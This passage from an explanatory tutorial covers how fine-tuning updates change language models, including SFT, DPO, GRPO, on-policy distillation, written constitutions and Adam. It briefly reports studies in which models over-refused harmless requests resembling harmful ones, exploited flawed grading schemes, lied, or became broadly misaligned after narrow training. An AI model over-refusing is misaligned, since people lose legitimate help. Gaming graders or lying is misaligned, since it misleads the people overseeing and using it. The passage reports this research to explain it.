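| (2, −1) | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 0.329 | 0.306 |

The update does not affect a prompt with the vector (2, −1), because that vector is at a right angle to (1, 2). On a prompt with the vector (1, −1), the update makes "unclear" *less* probable.

In the toy example, the program could choose an update that doesn't affect "Your report is". Changing the row for "unclear" in the direction (−1, 2) raises its logit on (1, 2) and has no effect on (2, 1). But that change alters the logit for every vector that isn't a multiple of (2, 1). Longer vectors leave more directions unaffected, but the number is still limited. Each row of Kimi K3's output layer presumably has 7,168 weights, to match its token vectors. Any change to such a row can leave at most 7,167 independent directions unaffected,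 while the number of possible prompts has no practical limit. Ordinary gradient descent also has no step that protects other prompts, because it calculates the update only from the examples in the batch.

Even the prompt at a right angle keeps the same output only because the toy update changes nothing before the output layer. If training also changed the earlier layers, that prompt's vector, (2, −1), could change too.

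### The three factors in an update's effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, applied a general version of this calculation to language models. It predicts how one update on a training prompt $x_u$ changes the log probabilities on another prompt $x_o$. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives it with the chain rule:

$$\Delta \log p(x_o) \approx -\eta \, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u)$$

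The symbol $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the other three factors are:

- $G$, the gap on the training prompt. With cross-entropy loss, it is probability minus target: 0.665, −0.755 and 0.090 in the toy.
- $K$, the similarity between the two prompts as the model computes them. It compares how the logits on each prompt respond to changes in the weights, and sums over all the weights. If two prompts rely on the same weights in the same way, $K$ is large. When only the output layer changes, it reduces to the overlap between the final vectors.
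- $A$, a correction for the softmax. It subtracts the average change in the logits, weighted by the probabilities on $x_o$, because a token gains probability only if its logit does better than that average.

On the toy's training prompt, $K$ is 5. Multiplying $K$ by $G$ and by −0.1 gives logit changes of −0.333, +0.378 and −0.045. Their weighted average is −0.133. Subtracting it from each leaves −0.200 for "brilliant", +0.511 for "unclear" and +0.088 for "long". As before, "long" gains because its logit fell by less than the average.

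Ren uses a small network that recognises handwritten digits to show how an update on one example affects others. One update on a picture of a 4, with a large learning rate to make the effect visible, also made the network more likely to answer "4" when shown a 9. It hardly changed the answer for a 0, which looks less like a 4. Over many updates these effects accumulated, so the network gave more probability to digits that resembled the one in the picture. The effects faded as the network finished learning.

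In a language model, the same calculation applies to every pair made of one token from the training answer and one from the answer being watched, and the effects add up. Ren and Sutherland hypothesize that this may explain why a fine-tuned model sometimes answers one question with phrases or facts from the training answer to another.

### Measuring the similarity in language models

Calculating $K$ exactly is impractical for a large model because it requires comparing the effect of every weight on every token in the vocabulary. Two groups have estimated it using more manageable methods.

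Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, looked only at the first token of the answer, which largely determines whether a model refuses. They fine-tuned three open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests whose target answers were refusals. The two larger models then refused more than 90 percent of harmful requests. But all three also refused more than 20 percent of harmless requests that sound harmful, such as "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program.

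During training, the researchers estimated $K$ between small groups of prompts, 25 of each kind. The similarity between the harmful requests and the harmless look-alikes was high throughout, so every update that made the model more likely to refuse a harmful request also made it more likely to refuse the look-alikes. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing an ordinary request to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10 percent partway through training. Lu and colleagues then added a stage before the refusal training that pushed apart the model's internal vectors for the two groups. This reduced unnecessary refusals while the model continued to refuse harmful requests, which is better evidence for the role of $K$ than the fact that both refusal probabilities rose together.

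Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, split the effect of an update into a part that comes from the output layer and a part that comes from all the earlier layers. For the probability of a single token, the output layer's part is

$$\eta \, (g_o \cdot g_u)(h_o \cdot h_u)$$

where $g_u$ is the gap on the training prompt and $g_o$ is the corresponding gap for the token being watched. In the toy, for "unclear" on its own training prompt, this gives 0.1 × 1.021 × 5 = 0.511, the same prediction as before. The final vectors of real prompts usually have a positive overlap, so the right angle and the negative overlap in the toy examples are less typical. Whether an update helps or hurts another answer then depends mostly on the gaps. If they point the same way, the other answer gains. If they conflict, it loses, which is one way for fine-tuning to damage things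 a model used to do well.

The part from the earlier layers matters most when two answers share few words. Ren and colleagues tried to find translations of English questions among examples in Chinese, French, Korean and Spanish, using only the predicted effect of an update. With the output layer's part alone, the method found the right example for 49 percent of general-knowledge questions and 45 percent of school maths problems. Adding an estimate of the earlier layers' part raised these figures to 63 and 60 percent. By this measure, training on an English answer also affects the same answer in other languages.

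The predictions help a little in choosing training data. Ren and colleagues ranked the maths examples by how much each was predicted to improve the answers they cared about, then fine-tuned on the top 5 percent. A model with 1.5 billion weights then solved 63.6 percent of test problems, compared with 61.0 percent after training on a random 5 percent. For a model with 3 billion weights, the figures were 31.3 and 29.5 percent.

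The researchers also examined how long training affects later updates. The gradient reaches every earlier layer through the output layer. In the toy example, the output weights turn the gap (0.665, −0.755, 0.090) into the much shorter vector (0.115, 0.230). If they shortened it further, every earlier layer would receive a weaker signal from the same mistake. During further training on about 100 million tokens of medical text from PubMed, this signal weakened for maths, programming and general questions, but not for PubMed text. Later versions of the model also learned those other subjects more slowly. Restoring the output layer's original weights recovered part of the lost speed, so changes in the output layer caused only part of the slowdown.

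*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) extends the decomposition from single tokens to properties of the whole answer, such as being a refusal or having a positive tone. If the model's answer will have the property with probability $q$, the paper's formula for the effect of an update contains the factor $q(1-q)$. This factor is 0.25 when $q$ is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when $q$ is 0.99, so the same change to the logits shifts $q$ much more in the first case. The formula also predicts that if later fine-tuning weakens a behaviour, the model will relearn it faster than it first learned it. Huang and colleagues confirmed this for safety training, for tone, and for models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training.

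### What a one-step prediction leaves out

The gradient gives the slope of the loss at the current weights. The prediction assumes that slope stays constant for the whole step, but it changes as the weights change. The decomposition predicted that the log probability of "unclear" would rise by 0.511, but it rose by 0.461. The error is proportionally larger for "long", which was predicted to rise by 0.088 but rose by 0.038. All three tokens are off by the same amount, about 0.05, because the logits in the toy example change exactly as predicted and only the softmax introduces an error.

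The prediction is much more accurate for smaller steps. At a learning rate of 0.01, the predicted rise for "unclear" is 0.0511 and the actual rise is 0.0506. Cutting the step to a tenth makes the error roughly a hundred times smaller, because the part the approximation ignores grows with the square of the step.

A full model adds another source of error, because its layers multiply one another's outputs. If a weight $w$ multiplies a number $h$ and both change, the new product is

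$$(w + \Delta w)(h + \Delta h) = wh + w\,\Delta h + h\,\Delta w + \Delta w\,\Delta h$$

The one-step prediction includes the two middle terms and drops the last, which is tiny for small changes. Over thousands of updates, the weights can move far enough for that term to matter, and the similarity $K$ between two prompts then changes too.

Researchers analyzing a whole training run usually assume that $K$ stays fairly stable, or at least that its ranking of which prompts affect each other most does. In the digit network, this ranking shifted for about the first 30 passes through the data and was fairly steady afterwards. This supports using the assumption for fine-tuning, which starts from a trained model, and it agrees with the steady similarities that Lu and colleagues measured. AdamW makes the analysis harder because each of its steps also depends on gradients from earlier examples.

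### When fine-tuning stays close to a straight line

A stronger simplification uses the slopes at the starting weights for the whole run. This replaces the model with a *linearized* one, whose output changes in proportion to how far each weight has moved:

$$\text{output} \approx \text{starting output} + \text{starting slopes} \cdot \text{change in the weights}$$

If this were accurate, $K$ would never change, and with squared error as the loss, researchers could calculate the result of fine-tuning from a formula without doing the training. Sadhika Malladi and colleagues found in 2023 that only some fine-tuning behaves this way.

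Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, made it more likely by adding a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their starting values. Its strength is a number, $\lambda$. They applied the pull only where moving back would also lower the training loss. With a constant penalty, they proved that the distance the weights travel by time $t$ is at most a fixed constant times

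$$\frac{1 - e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}$$

This levels off at $1/\lambda$, whereas without the penalty the limit keeps growing with $t$. They also proved a limit on how much the real model's output can differ from the linearized model's, but that limit still grows with training time, so it offers little assurance about a very long run.

The main test used RoBERTa-base, an older model with 125 million weights, and trained small added matrices instead of the original weights. The results for judging whether film reviews are positive or negative were:

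| Penalty λ | Distance the weights moved | Difference from the linearized model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |

A strong penalty kept the model closer to its linearized version, and a moderate one reduced accuracy little or not at all. However, the difference between the model and its linearized version did not fall steadily as the penalty increased. With no penalty, the weights moved furthest, but the difference was smaller than with a penalty of 0.1. On a second task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, the difference fell unevenly from 1.47 without a penalty to 1.06 with the strongest one, which also reduced accuracy from about 80 to 75 percent.

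The mathematics covers squared error and plain gradient descent, while the experiments used cross-entropy and AdamW. More importantly, it covers only fine-tuning with the added penalty. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues think that fine-tuning may often stay near the starting weights without the penalty, but they haven't proved how close it then stays to the linearized model. They also tested small models that sort texts into two classes, which is very different from training a large model to write.

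They did find a practical use for $K$. Before fine-tuning, they calculated from 32 training examples how unevenly the linearized model would learn. With the same matrices in the same layers, this number correctly ranked four tasks by difficulty. For the largest task, sorting Yelp reviews, the calculation took about four minutes and the fine-tuning took nearly 13 hours.

It was much less useful for choosing which weights to train. On IMDb film reviews, the number varied about 600-fold between choices of layers and matrices, but accuracy stayed between 89.49 and 89.56 percent.

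## Choosing the feedback: examples, comparisons or rewards

In the last section's update, someone had supplied the right word, "unclear". Developers can also fine-tune on a choice between two answers, or on a score for an answer the model produced itself. Backpropagation works the same way in every case, but the gap at the output layer differs. That gap determines whether each token's logit rises or falls, and by how much.

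The table shows the toy model's probabilities after one update with each kind of feedback. The starting weights and the learning rate of 0.1 are the same as before.

| Feedback after "Your essay is" | brilliant | unclear | long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Example: "unclear" | 0.518 | 0.388 | 0.094 |
| Comparison: "unclear" is better than "brilliant" | 0.562 | 0.341 | 0.098 |
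| Score of −1 for "brilliant" | 0.603 | 0.296 | 0.101 |
| Score of −1 for "long" | 0.735 | 0.219 | 0.045 |

In the last row, a penalty for "long" made "brilliant" more likely and "unclear" less likely, although the feedback concerned neither word.

### Examples: raising the probability of a given answer

Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, uses example answers. Each training example has a prompt and an answer, and the program normally counts the loss only on the answer. Developers call this masking. If $m_t$ is 1 for the answer's tokens and 0 for the prompt's, the loss is

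$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t m_t \ln p(y_t \mid \text{all earlier tokens})$$

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer*, part of the manual for a commercial training service, therefore calls the answer's tokens "weight=1 tokens". In the school tool, the prompt contains a student's whole essay and the answer is a short comment. Without the mask, most of the loss would come from the essay, and the model would mainly learn to write like the students. Even with the mask, the essay influences the update, because attention carries information from it to the positions where the model predicts the comment.

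An example also raises the probability of answers that resemble it. Ren and Sutherland trained small models on answers that people had preferred, and tracked other answers to 500 of the same prompts. Rephrasings of the preferred answers and answers that people had rejected both became more probable at first, then less probable as the models concentrated probability on the exact training answers. Randomly shuffled words became less probable from the start. A good and a bad answer to the same question often share most of their wording, so training on the good one can temporarily make the bad one more probable too.

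### Comparisons: reward models and DPO

A teacher may find it easier to pick the better of two comments than to write a good one. The older way to use such choices is to train a *reward model*, a second model that gives an answer a single score. It is typically a copy of the language model with one row of weights in place of the output layer. If the reward model gives the preferred answer a score of $r^+$ and the rejected one $r^-$, its loss is

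$$L = -\ln \sigma(r^+ - r^-), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability that people prefer the first answer. Scores of 1.5 and 0.5 give 0.731, and so do scores of 11.5 and 10.5. After training on thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score new answers, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that score well.

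A reward model is reliable only for answers like those it has seen, so developers also limit how far the language model can move. They measure the distance with the *KL divergence*. If $p_i$ is the current probability of token $i$ and $q_i$ is its probability under a frozen copy, the reference model, then

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. The toy update on the example "unclear" produced a divergence of 0.053, and the penalty for "brilliant" produced one of 0.009. A *KL penalty* lowers the reward by $\beta$ times the divergence, where $\beta$ is a number the developer chooses.

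With this penalty, the best possible distribution gives each answer its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose "unclear" has a reward of 1 and the other words have a reward of 0. With $\beta = 1$, the best model gives "unclear" and "brilliant" a probability of 0.468 each. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives "unclear" a probability of more than 0.999.

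*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023, uses this formula in reverse. If a model is the best one for some reward, that reward must equal $\beta \ln(p/q)$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Putting this into the reward model's loss cancels the constant, and the developer no longer needs a separate reward model:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{p(y^+)}{q(y^+)} - \beta \ln \frac{p(y^-)}{q(y^-)}\right)$$

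Here $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. Training starts with $p$ equal to $q$, so $\sigma$ starts at 0.5. If $a$ is the current value of $\sigma$, the gradient pushes the log-probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down, each with a strength of $\beta(1 - a)$.

The comparison in the table uses $\beta = 1$ to make the effect visible, though developers often choose about 0.1. The update raised the logit of "unclear" by 0.25, lowered that of "brilliant" by 0.25 and left "long" unchanged. It also raised $a$ to 0.622, so the next update would be about a quarter smaller. DPO's updates on a pair continue to shrink as the model separates the pair more clearly.

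### When a push down helps the wrong answer

DPO often makes the preferred answer less likely, while the probability of the rejected answer falls faster. Ren and Sutherland traced this to the *squeezing effect*, in which pushing down an already unlikely answer moves probability mostly to the answer that was already most likely.

The last row of the opening table is a small example of this. Pushing a token down reverses the sign of the example gradient, so the logit of "long" falls by 0.455 and the logit of every other token rises in proportion to that token's probability. "Brilliant" gains 0.333 and "unclear" gains 0.122. The average gain, weighted by probability, is 0.210, so "unclear" loses probability even though its logit rises. Penalising "brilliant" doesn't have this effect, because it takes probability from the most likely token.

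DPO also pushes up the probability of the preferred answer. At the first word where the two answers differ, the context is the same for both, so the pushes on all words other than those two cancel, as they did for "long" in the comparison. After that word the contexts differ, and the rest of the rejected answer receives only the push down. If another model or a person wrote that answer, many of its tokens may already be very unlikely under the model being trained.

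Ren and Sutherland checked this with 5,000 comparisons and models of up to 2.8 billion weights. They recorded the log probability of the model's top-ranked token at each position in the preferred answers. Over eight passes of DPO, the total for an answer rose from −113 to −63, while nearly every other answer they tracked lost probability. They think this may explain why models sometimes repeat the same phrases after too much DPO.

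Their remedy was to run SFT first on both the preferred and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began. Before DPO, this model did slightly worse than one trained only on preferred answers. After four passes of DPO, it won 69 percent of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60 percent of those judged by Claude.

Later methods weaken the push against rejected answers. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) treats this push as a necessary part of learning from comparisons and reduces it only where the rejected answer has become extremely unlikely. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, did something similar for a model that also processes images. On one general test, SFT raised the model's score from 84.9 to 86.2, ordinary DPO left it at 84.9, and their version raised it to 89.6. They also changed the SFT stage, but their ablation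 tests, which remove one part of the method at a time, indicated that most of the gain came from the weaker push.

### Rewards: scoring what the model wrote

In reinforcement learning, or RL, the model samples an answer and something scores it. The scorer may be a reward model, a program that checks a sum or runs tests on code, or another language model with a marking scheme, and a flawed scorer will reinforce the wrong behaviour. The basic method is the *policy gradient*. It treats the sampled answer as if it were an SFT example and multiplies the gradient by the score, $A$:

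$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = A\,(p_i - t_i)$$

where $t_i$ is now 1 for the token that the model sampled. A score of +1 for "unclear" gives exactly the same update as the SFT example. A score of 2 doubles the push, and a negative score reverses it.

Suppose the model samples "brilliant" and a teacher scores it −1. The gradient on the logits is 0.335 for "brilliant", −0.245 for "unclear" and −0.090 for "long". After the update, the logits are 1.833, 1.122 and 0.045, and the probabilities are 0.603, 0.296 and 0.101. Both alternatives became more probable, but "unclear" gained more because it was already more probable, not because the teacher preferred it. If the essay had been clear but far too long, the same score would have produced the same update, because a reward measures how good an answer was without specifying what to write instead.

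A whole comment normally gets one score, which the training program applies to every token. If a comment makes three fair points and ends with false praise, a low score makes all of it less likely, including the fair points. The model can only learn that the praise was the problem over many samples, as fair points also appear in comments with higher scores.

A widely used method, *group relative policy optimization* or GRPO, compares answers to the same prompt. DeepSeek's researchers published it in 2024 and used it to train R1. With a group of four, it works like this:

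1. The program samples four answers. Say the toy model writes "brilliant" three times and "unclear" once.
2. A grader gives 1 to a frank comment and 0 to any other, so "unclear" scores 1 and each "brilliant" scores 0.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean score, 0.25, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.433. The results, called *advantages*, are +1.732 for "unclear" and −0.577 for each "brilliant".
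4. It multiplies each answer's gradient by its advantage, averages the four and updates the weights.

In the toy example, this step changes the probabilities to 0.576, 0.327 and 0.097. With the raw scores, the three answers that scored 0 would have had no effect. Subtracting the mean gives them negative advantages, which push their probabilities down. It also means that if every answer in a group gets the same score, the advantages are all zero and the group changes nothing, which is common when a problem is much too easy or much too hard.

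GRPO also limits each step. In the notation of Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Sampled Token*, the program maximises, for each token,

$$\min\left(\gamma A,\ \text{clip}(\gamma, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\right) - \beta\,\text{KL}$$

where $\gamma$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the push on "unclear" stops once its probability passes 0.294, and the push on "brilliant" stops below 0.532. After the step above, a second update on the same four answers would therefore still push "brilliant" down but would no longer push "unclear" up. The last term is the KL penalty. It pulls the model back towards the reference model, though some developers leave it out.

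RL can directly reinforce only what the model samples. About a third of groups of four from the toy model would contain no "unclear". Peng and colleagues show that training can make this worse. The model samples its most likely token most often, so that token is reinforced most often, and penalising a less likely token also shifts probability towards the most likely one. Four draws from the toy model contain 1.98 different words on average. If the probability of "brilliant" rose to 0.98 and the other two words had 0.01 each, the average would be 1.08, and the grader would rarely have different words to compare.

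Peng and colleagues showed the problem with a small puzzle that had six correct sequences of moves. After training with GRPO, the model produced only one of them. Adding a bonus for randomness kept all six, but only 48 percent of the model's answers were correct. Their own method spreads part of each increase in probability over the most likely alternatives and penalises the model's top choice more heavily when it is wrong. It kept all six sequences, and every answer was correct. In mathematics, too, they found that GRPO improved the chance of a correct first attempt more than the chance of finding a solution in many attempts.

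### Letting a teacher model grade every token

RL is *on-policy* training, meaning the model learns from answers it has just sampled. SFT is usually *off-policy*, because a person or another model wrote the answers. During SFT, the model learns to predict each word from the words that precede it in the training answer. If it later makes a mistake early in its own answer that the training answers never contain, it has to continue from text unlike its training data, and errors can build up. On-policy training includes the model's own mistakes, but RL normally gives each answer only one score.

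*On-policy distillation* combines the model's own answers with feedback on every token. The model in training, the student, samples an answer. A stronger model, the teacher, then reads it and computes the probability it would have given to each token. The advantage of each token is

$$A_t = \ln p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \ln p_{\text{student}}(y_t)$$

Suppose a teacher assigns probabilities of 0.2 to "brilliant", 0.7 to "unclear" and 0.1 to "long". The advantage is −1.20 if the toy student samples "brilliant" and +1.05 if it samples "unclear". The program then uses the policy gradient as before.

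Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a small model that answered a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher's probabilities led to large penalties on the tokens where the reasoning went wrong, but hardly any on the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text. A single score for the whole answer could not have penalized these tokens differently.

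On-policy distillation can take far less compute than RL. Thinking Machines Lab cites results that Alibaba's Qwen team reported in 2025 for a model with 8 billion weights. After SFT on a teacher's answers, the model scored 55.0 percent on AIME'24, a set of competition maths problems. RL raised the score to 67.6 percent in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 percent in 1,800. These figures exclude the compute used to produce the teacher. In a separate test, the lab trained a model with RL for 70 steps and then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original, which matched the trained model in fewer than 10 steps.

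The method can also restore skills that other training has damaged. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own company documents mixed with ordinary chat. Accuracy on questions about the company rose from 18 to 36 percent, but accuracy on an instruction-following test fell from 85 to 79 percent. The lab then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. Accuracy on the instruction-following test recovered to 83 percent, and accuracy on the company questions rose to 41 percent.

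On-policy distillation minimises the reverse KL, which is the KL divergence with the student's probabilities as its first argument. *Muted Distillation* (2026) explains that this penalises the student for producing what the teacher would not, but not for leaving out some of the teacher's answers. If a teacher uses two good openings equally often and the student uses only one of them, the reverse KL is only 0.69. The KL divergence in the other direction, which SFT on a teacher's answers minimises, would be infinite. With on-policy distillation, the student may therefore learn one good way of answering and lose the others.

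According to Lambert, DeepSeek used on-policy distillation to combine its specialist models into V4, and Nvidia did the same for Nemotron 3 Ultra. A variant that takes less compute uses a single model as both student and teacher, and gives the teacher copy extra information such as the solution to a maths problem. But in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) tested five models that reason at length before answering and found that this variant made them worse on long chains of reasoning.

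### Written principles as a source of feedback

Companies also publish long documents about how their models should behave. These affect the weights only by shaping the feedback.

Suppose the school writes, "Every comment must name the essay's main weakness." The developer can add this sentence to the prompt, collect the resulting comments and use them as SFT examples with the sentence removed from the prompt. In an earlier toy example, an instruction to be frank raised the probability of "unclear" from 0.245 to 0.333. Training on answers sampled with that instruction would push the probability towards 0.333 even when the instruction is absent. The developer can also have a language model judge comments by the school's sentence, either choosing the better of two or scoring them for RL.

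Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) used two of these methods. A model criticised and revised its own answers using written principles, and Anthropic fine-tuned it on the revisions. A model then chose between pairs of answers according to the principles, and Anthropic used those choices to train a reward model. In OpenAI's *deliberative alignment* (2024), a model first reasoned about requests with the relevant safety rules in its prompt. OpenAI trained on the best of this reasoning with the rules removed from the prompt, then ran RL with a judge model that had access to the rules. *Open Character Training* (2025) turned hand-written constitutions for 11 personas into comparisons for DPO, followed by SFT.

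Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, published the whole process for a small constitution of five rules. These included honesty, avoiding harm and, as an easily measured test, a preference for six particular cheeses. They first fine-tuned OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on documents Claude had written about the rules. Next, they had the model answer questions with the constitution in its prompt, then trained it on the answers that fitted the rules, with the constitution removed from the prompt. Finally, they ran 60 steps of GRPO, with another Claude model scoring each answer against the constitution.

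The original model rarely chose the listed cheeses, while the trained models almost always did, with no constitution in the prompt. This is good evidence that the text had changed the weights. Its effect on behavior covered by the more serious rules was mixed. The trained models exploited flawed grading schemes less often than the original in short writing tasks, but about as often in one set of programming tasks. They lied less after the first two stages, but after the scored stage they lied nearly as often as the original model.

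It is unclear how much of a constitution should be given to explaining its rules. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that explaining the reasons for good behaviour can help the behaviour carry over to new situations. Khursheed and colleagues saw little difference between bare rules and rules that came with reasons, but the main reason they supplied was American interests, which is a strange basis for a rule about honesty.

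Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is far longer. According to Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), it has more than 35,000 tokens, over ten times as many as the system prompt Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5. It describes a model that is very helpful but also honest, thoughtful and caring about the world, and Anthropic has Claude models generate training data from it. Before Anthropic released the text, a user, Richard Weiss, got Opus 4.5 to recite a version of it that was not in the system prompt. Anthropic's Amanda Askell confirmed that the company had used the document in training.

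OpenAI's counterpart is the *Model Spec*, which it first published in 2024, partly as a guide for the people who prepare its training data. Either company can change a sentence in its document in a minute, but a released model will behave as before unless the company trains it on new feedback or puts the sentence in the prompt.

### How closely trained models follow the text

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI measured its own models' compliance with its Model Spec, using 596 short test conversations that cover 225 points in the document. In one, the developer has told the model to always reply with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. GPT-5 Thinking scored each reply from 1 to 7, given the Model Spec, the conversation and a note on what would count as compliance. A reply counted as compliant only if its median score over five gradings was 6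 or 7.

| Model | Replies that complied with the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Even the best of these models violated the Model Spec in about one in nine everyday conversations. Part of the improvement since GPT-4o comes from changes to the Model Spec itself. OpenAI revised it after training the older models, so Guo and Wolfe graded those models against rules that did not exist when OpenAI trained them.

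Outside tests give quite different figures. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, found that GPT-4o failed 70.7 percent of the strict rules that applied to it in the Model Spec, while two Claude models failed 0 and 9.1 percent of the strict rules in Anthropic's constitution. Their test covers a narrower set of rules, and one in four of its questions deliberately pressures the model. It also leaves out rules about prohibited content, which models usually follow well. The main judge was a Claude model. When two other companies' models graded the same answers, the ranking stayed the same, but one model's overall score varied by up to 22 percentage points.

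Judges can also apply a rule too literally. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) had each developer's model grade its own answers against the company's written guidelines. By this measure, Anthropic's models complied 82 percent of the time, OpenAI's 76 percent and Google's 64 percent. Judges marked several models down for explaining how to perform CPR, because the Model Spec called for a disclaimer and only generic advice in emergencies.

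A high score doesn't prove that the document caused the behaviour, since most well-trained assistants are honest and polite anyway. Rhodes and Singer adjusted for some documents being harder to follow than others, and found no clear sign that models follow their own developer's text better than other models do. Unusual rules give better evidence, as in the cheese example. One rule in the Model Spec was that refusals should be about one sentence long, with no preaching. Ahmed and colleagues found that OpenAI's models generally followed this rule, while most others did not, including Claude models that followed the Model Spec better overall.

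## Choosing which weights to train and how far to move them

Backpropagation calculates a gradient for every weight, whether the feedback is an example, a comparison or a score. The developer decides how many examples to combine in each update, how far the update should move the weights, and which weights it should change.

### Batches, passes and the learning rate

The *batch size* is the number of examples that go into each update. One pass through all the examples is an *epoch*. If the school tool's developer has 480 franker comments and uses batches of 16, each pass makes 30 updates, and three passes make 90.

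A larger batch makes the direction of each update steadier, because the quirks of individual comments partly cancel out. It also means fewer updates from the same data, so developers usually raise the learning rate to compensate. The *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) also recommends a longer *warm-up*, the period at the start of training when the learning rate climbs from near zero.

Extra passes over a small set of examples teach the model more, until it starts to memorise them. The best number of passes varies even between similar jobs. In *Super-Tuning*, Ilin, Zmushko and Richtárik (2026) compared one pass with three over a set of arithmetic problems, using two Llama models. When they trained all the weights, three passes worked better for both models, but when they trained only a small set of added weights, the larger model did better after one.

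Learning rates for real models are much lower than the 0.1 in the toy example. Ilin and colleagues got their best results from training all the weights at 0.00005.

### How Adam evens out the steps

Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. In the toy example, the second weight of "unclear" moved by 0.151 and the first weight of "long" by only 0.009. Gradients in a large model can differ by far more than that, so a learning rate that suits one matrix may be much too high for another.

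Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed the remedy that most developers now use, often as AdamW, a variant that also shrinks every weight slightly at each update. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient $g$ and another of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

Kingma and Ba suggest 0.9 for $\beta_1$ and 0.999 for $\beta_2$, so $m$ mostly reflects the last ten or so gradients and $v$ the last thousand. Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first. The program corrects this by dividing $m_t$ by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $v_t$ by $1-\beta_2^t$. It then updates the weight, with $\eta$ as the learning rate:

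$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

The hats mark the corrected averages, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number, usually $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero.

On the first update, $\hat m$ is the gradient and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is its absolute value. Their ratio is 1 or −1, so every weight moves by the learning rate. In the toy example, with a rate of 0.1, the row for "unclear" goes from (0.2, 0.4) to (0.3, 0.5), the row for "brilliant" drops to (0.3, 0.7), and the row for "long" becomes (−0.1, −0.1). The probability of "unclear" rises from 0.245 to 0.371.

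If a weight's gradient stays about the same from batch to batch, the ratio stays near 1. The gradient's size doesn't matter, because multiplying every gradient by 1,000 would multiply both the top and the bottom of the ratio by 1,000. When the gradient varies between batches, the step shrinks. For example, a gradient of 1 followed by a gradient of −1 gives a corrected average of −0.053, so the second step is about a twentieth of the learning rate.

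Some steps are larger or smaller than usual. At Kingma and Ba's settings, a weight can move by about 3.2 times the learning rate if its gradient becomes nonzero after a long time at zero. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) warns that $\epsilon$ can affect training when the average squared gradient is very small. For example, a steady gradient of $10^{-8}$ would halve the usual step.

The learning rate therefore roughly limits how far a weight can move. In 90 updates at 0.00005, few weights could move by more than 0.0045.

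### Signs of a bad learning rate

Suppose the toy model's next training example is a comment on a good report, where "brilliant" is the right word after "Your report is". The final vector for that prompt was (2, 1), and the model starts with a probability of 0.606 for "brilliant", which is a loss of 0.50. One Adam update on the essay example changes this as follows:

| Learning rate | "unclear" after "Your essay is" | "unclear" after "Your report is" | Loss on the report example |
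|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.245 | 0.272 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.371 | 0.405 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.992 | 0.993 | 5.21 |

At a rate of 1, the model has learned the essay example almost perfectly but would call nearly every report unclear. In a real run, a rate that is too high typically makes the loss jump between batches, or climb and stay high. The model may repeat one phrase or produce gibberish. If the rate is too low, the loss falls smoothly but slowly, and the model's answers change little by the end of the run.

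Developers usually find a good learning rate by trying several and comparing the loss on examples they kept out of training. Those examples also help them choose the number of passes through the training data. If the loss keeps falling on the training examples but rises on the held-out ones, the model is probably memorising.

### The memory needed to train every weight

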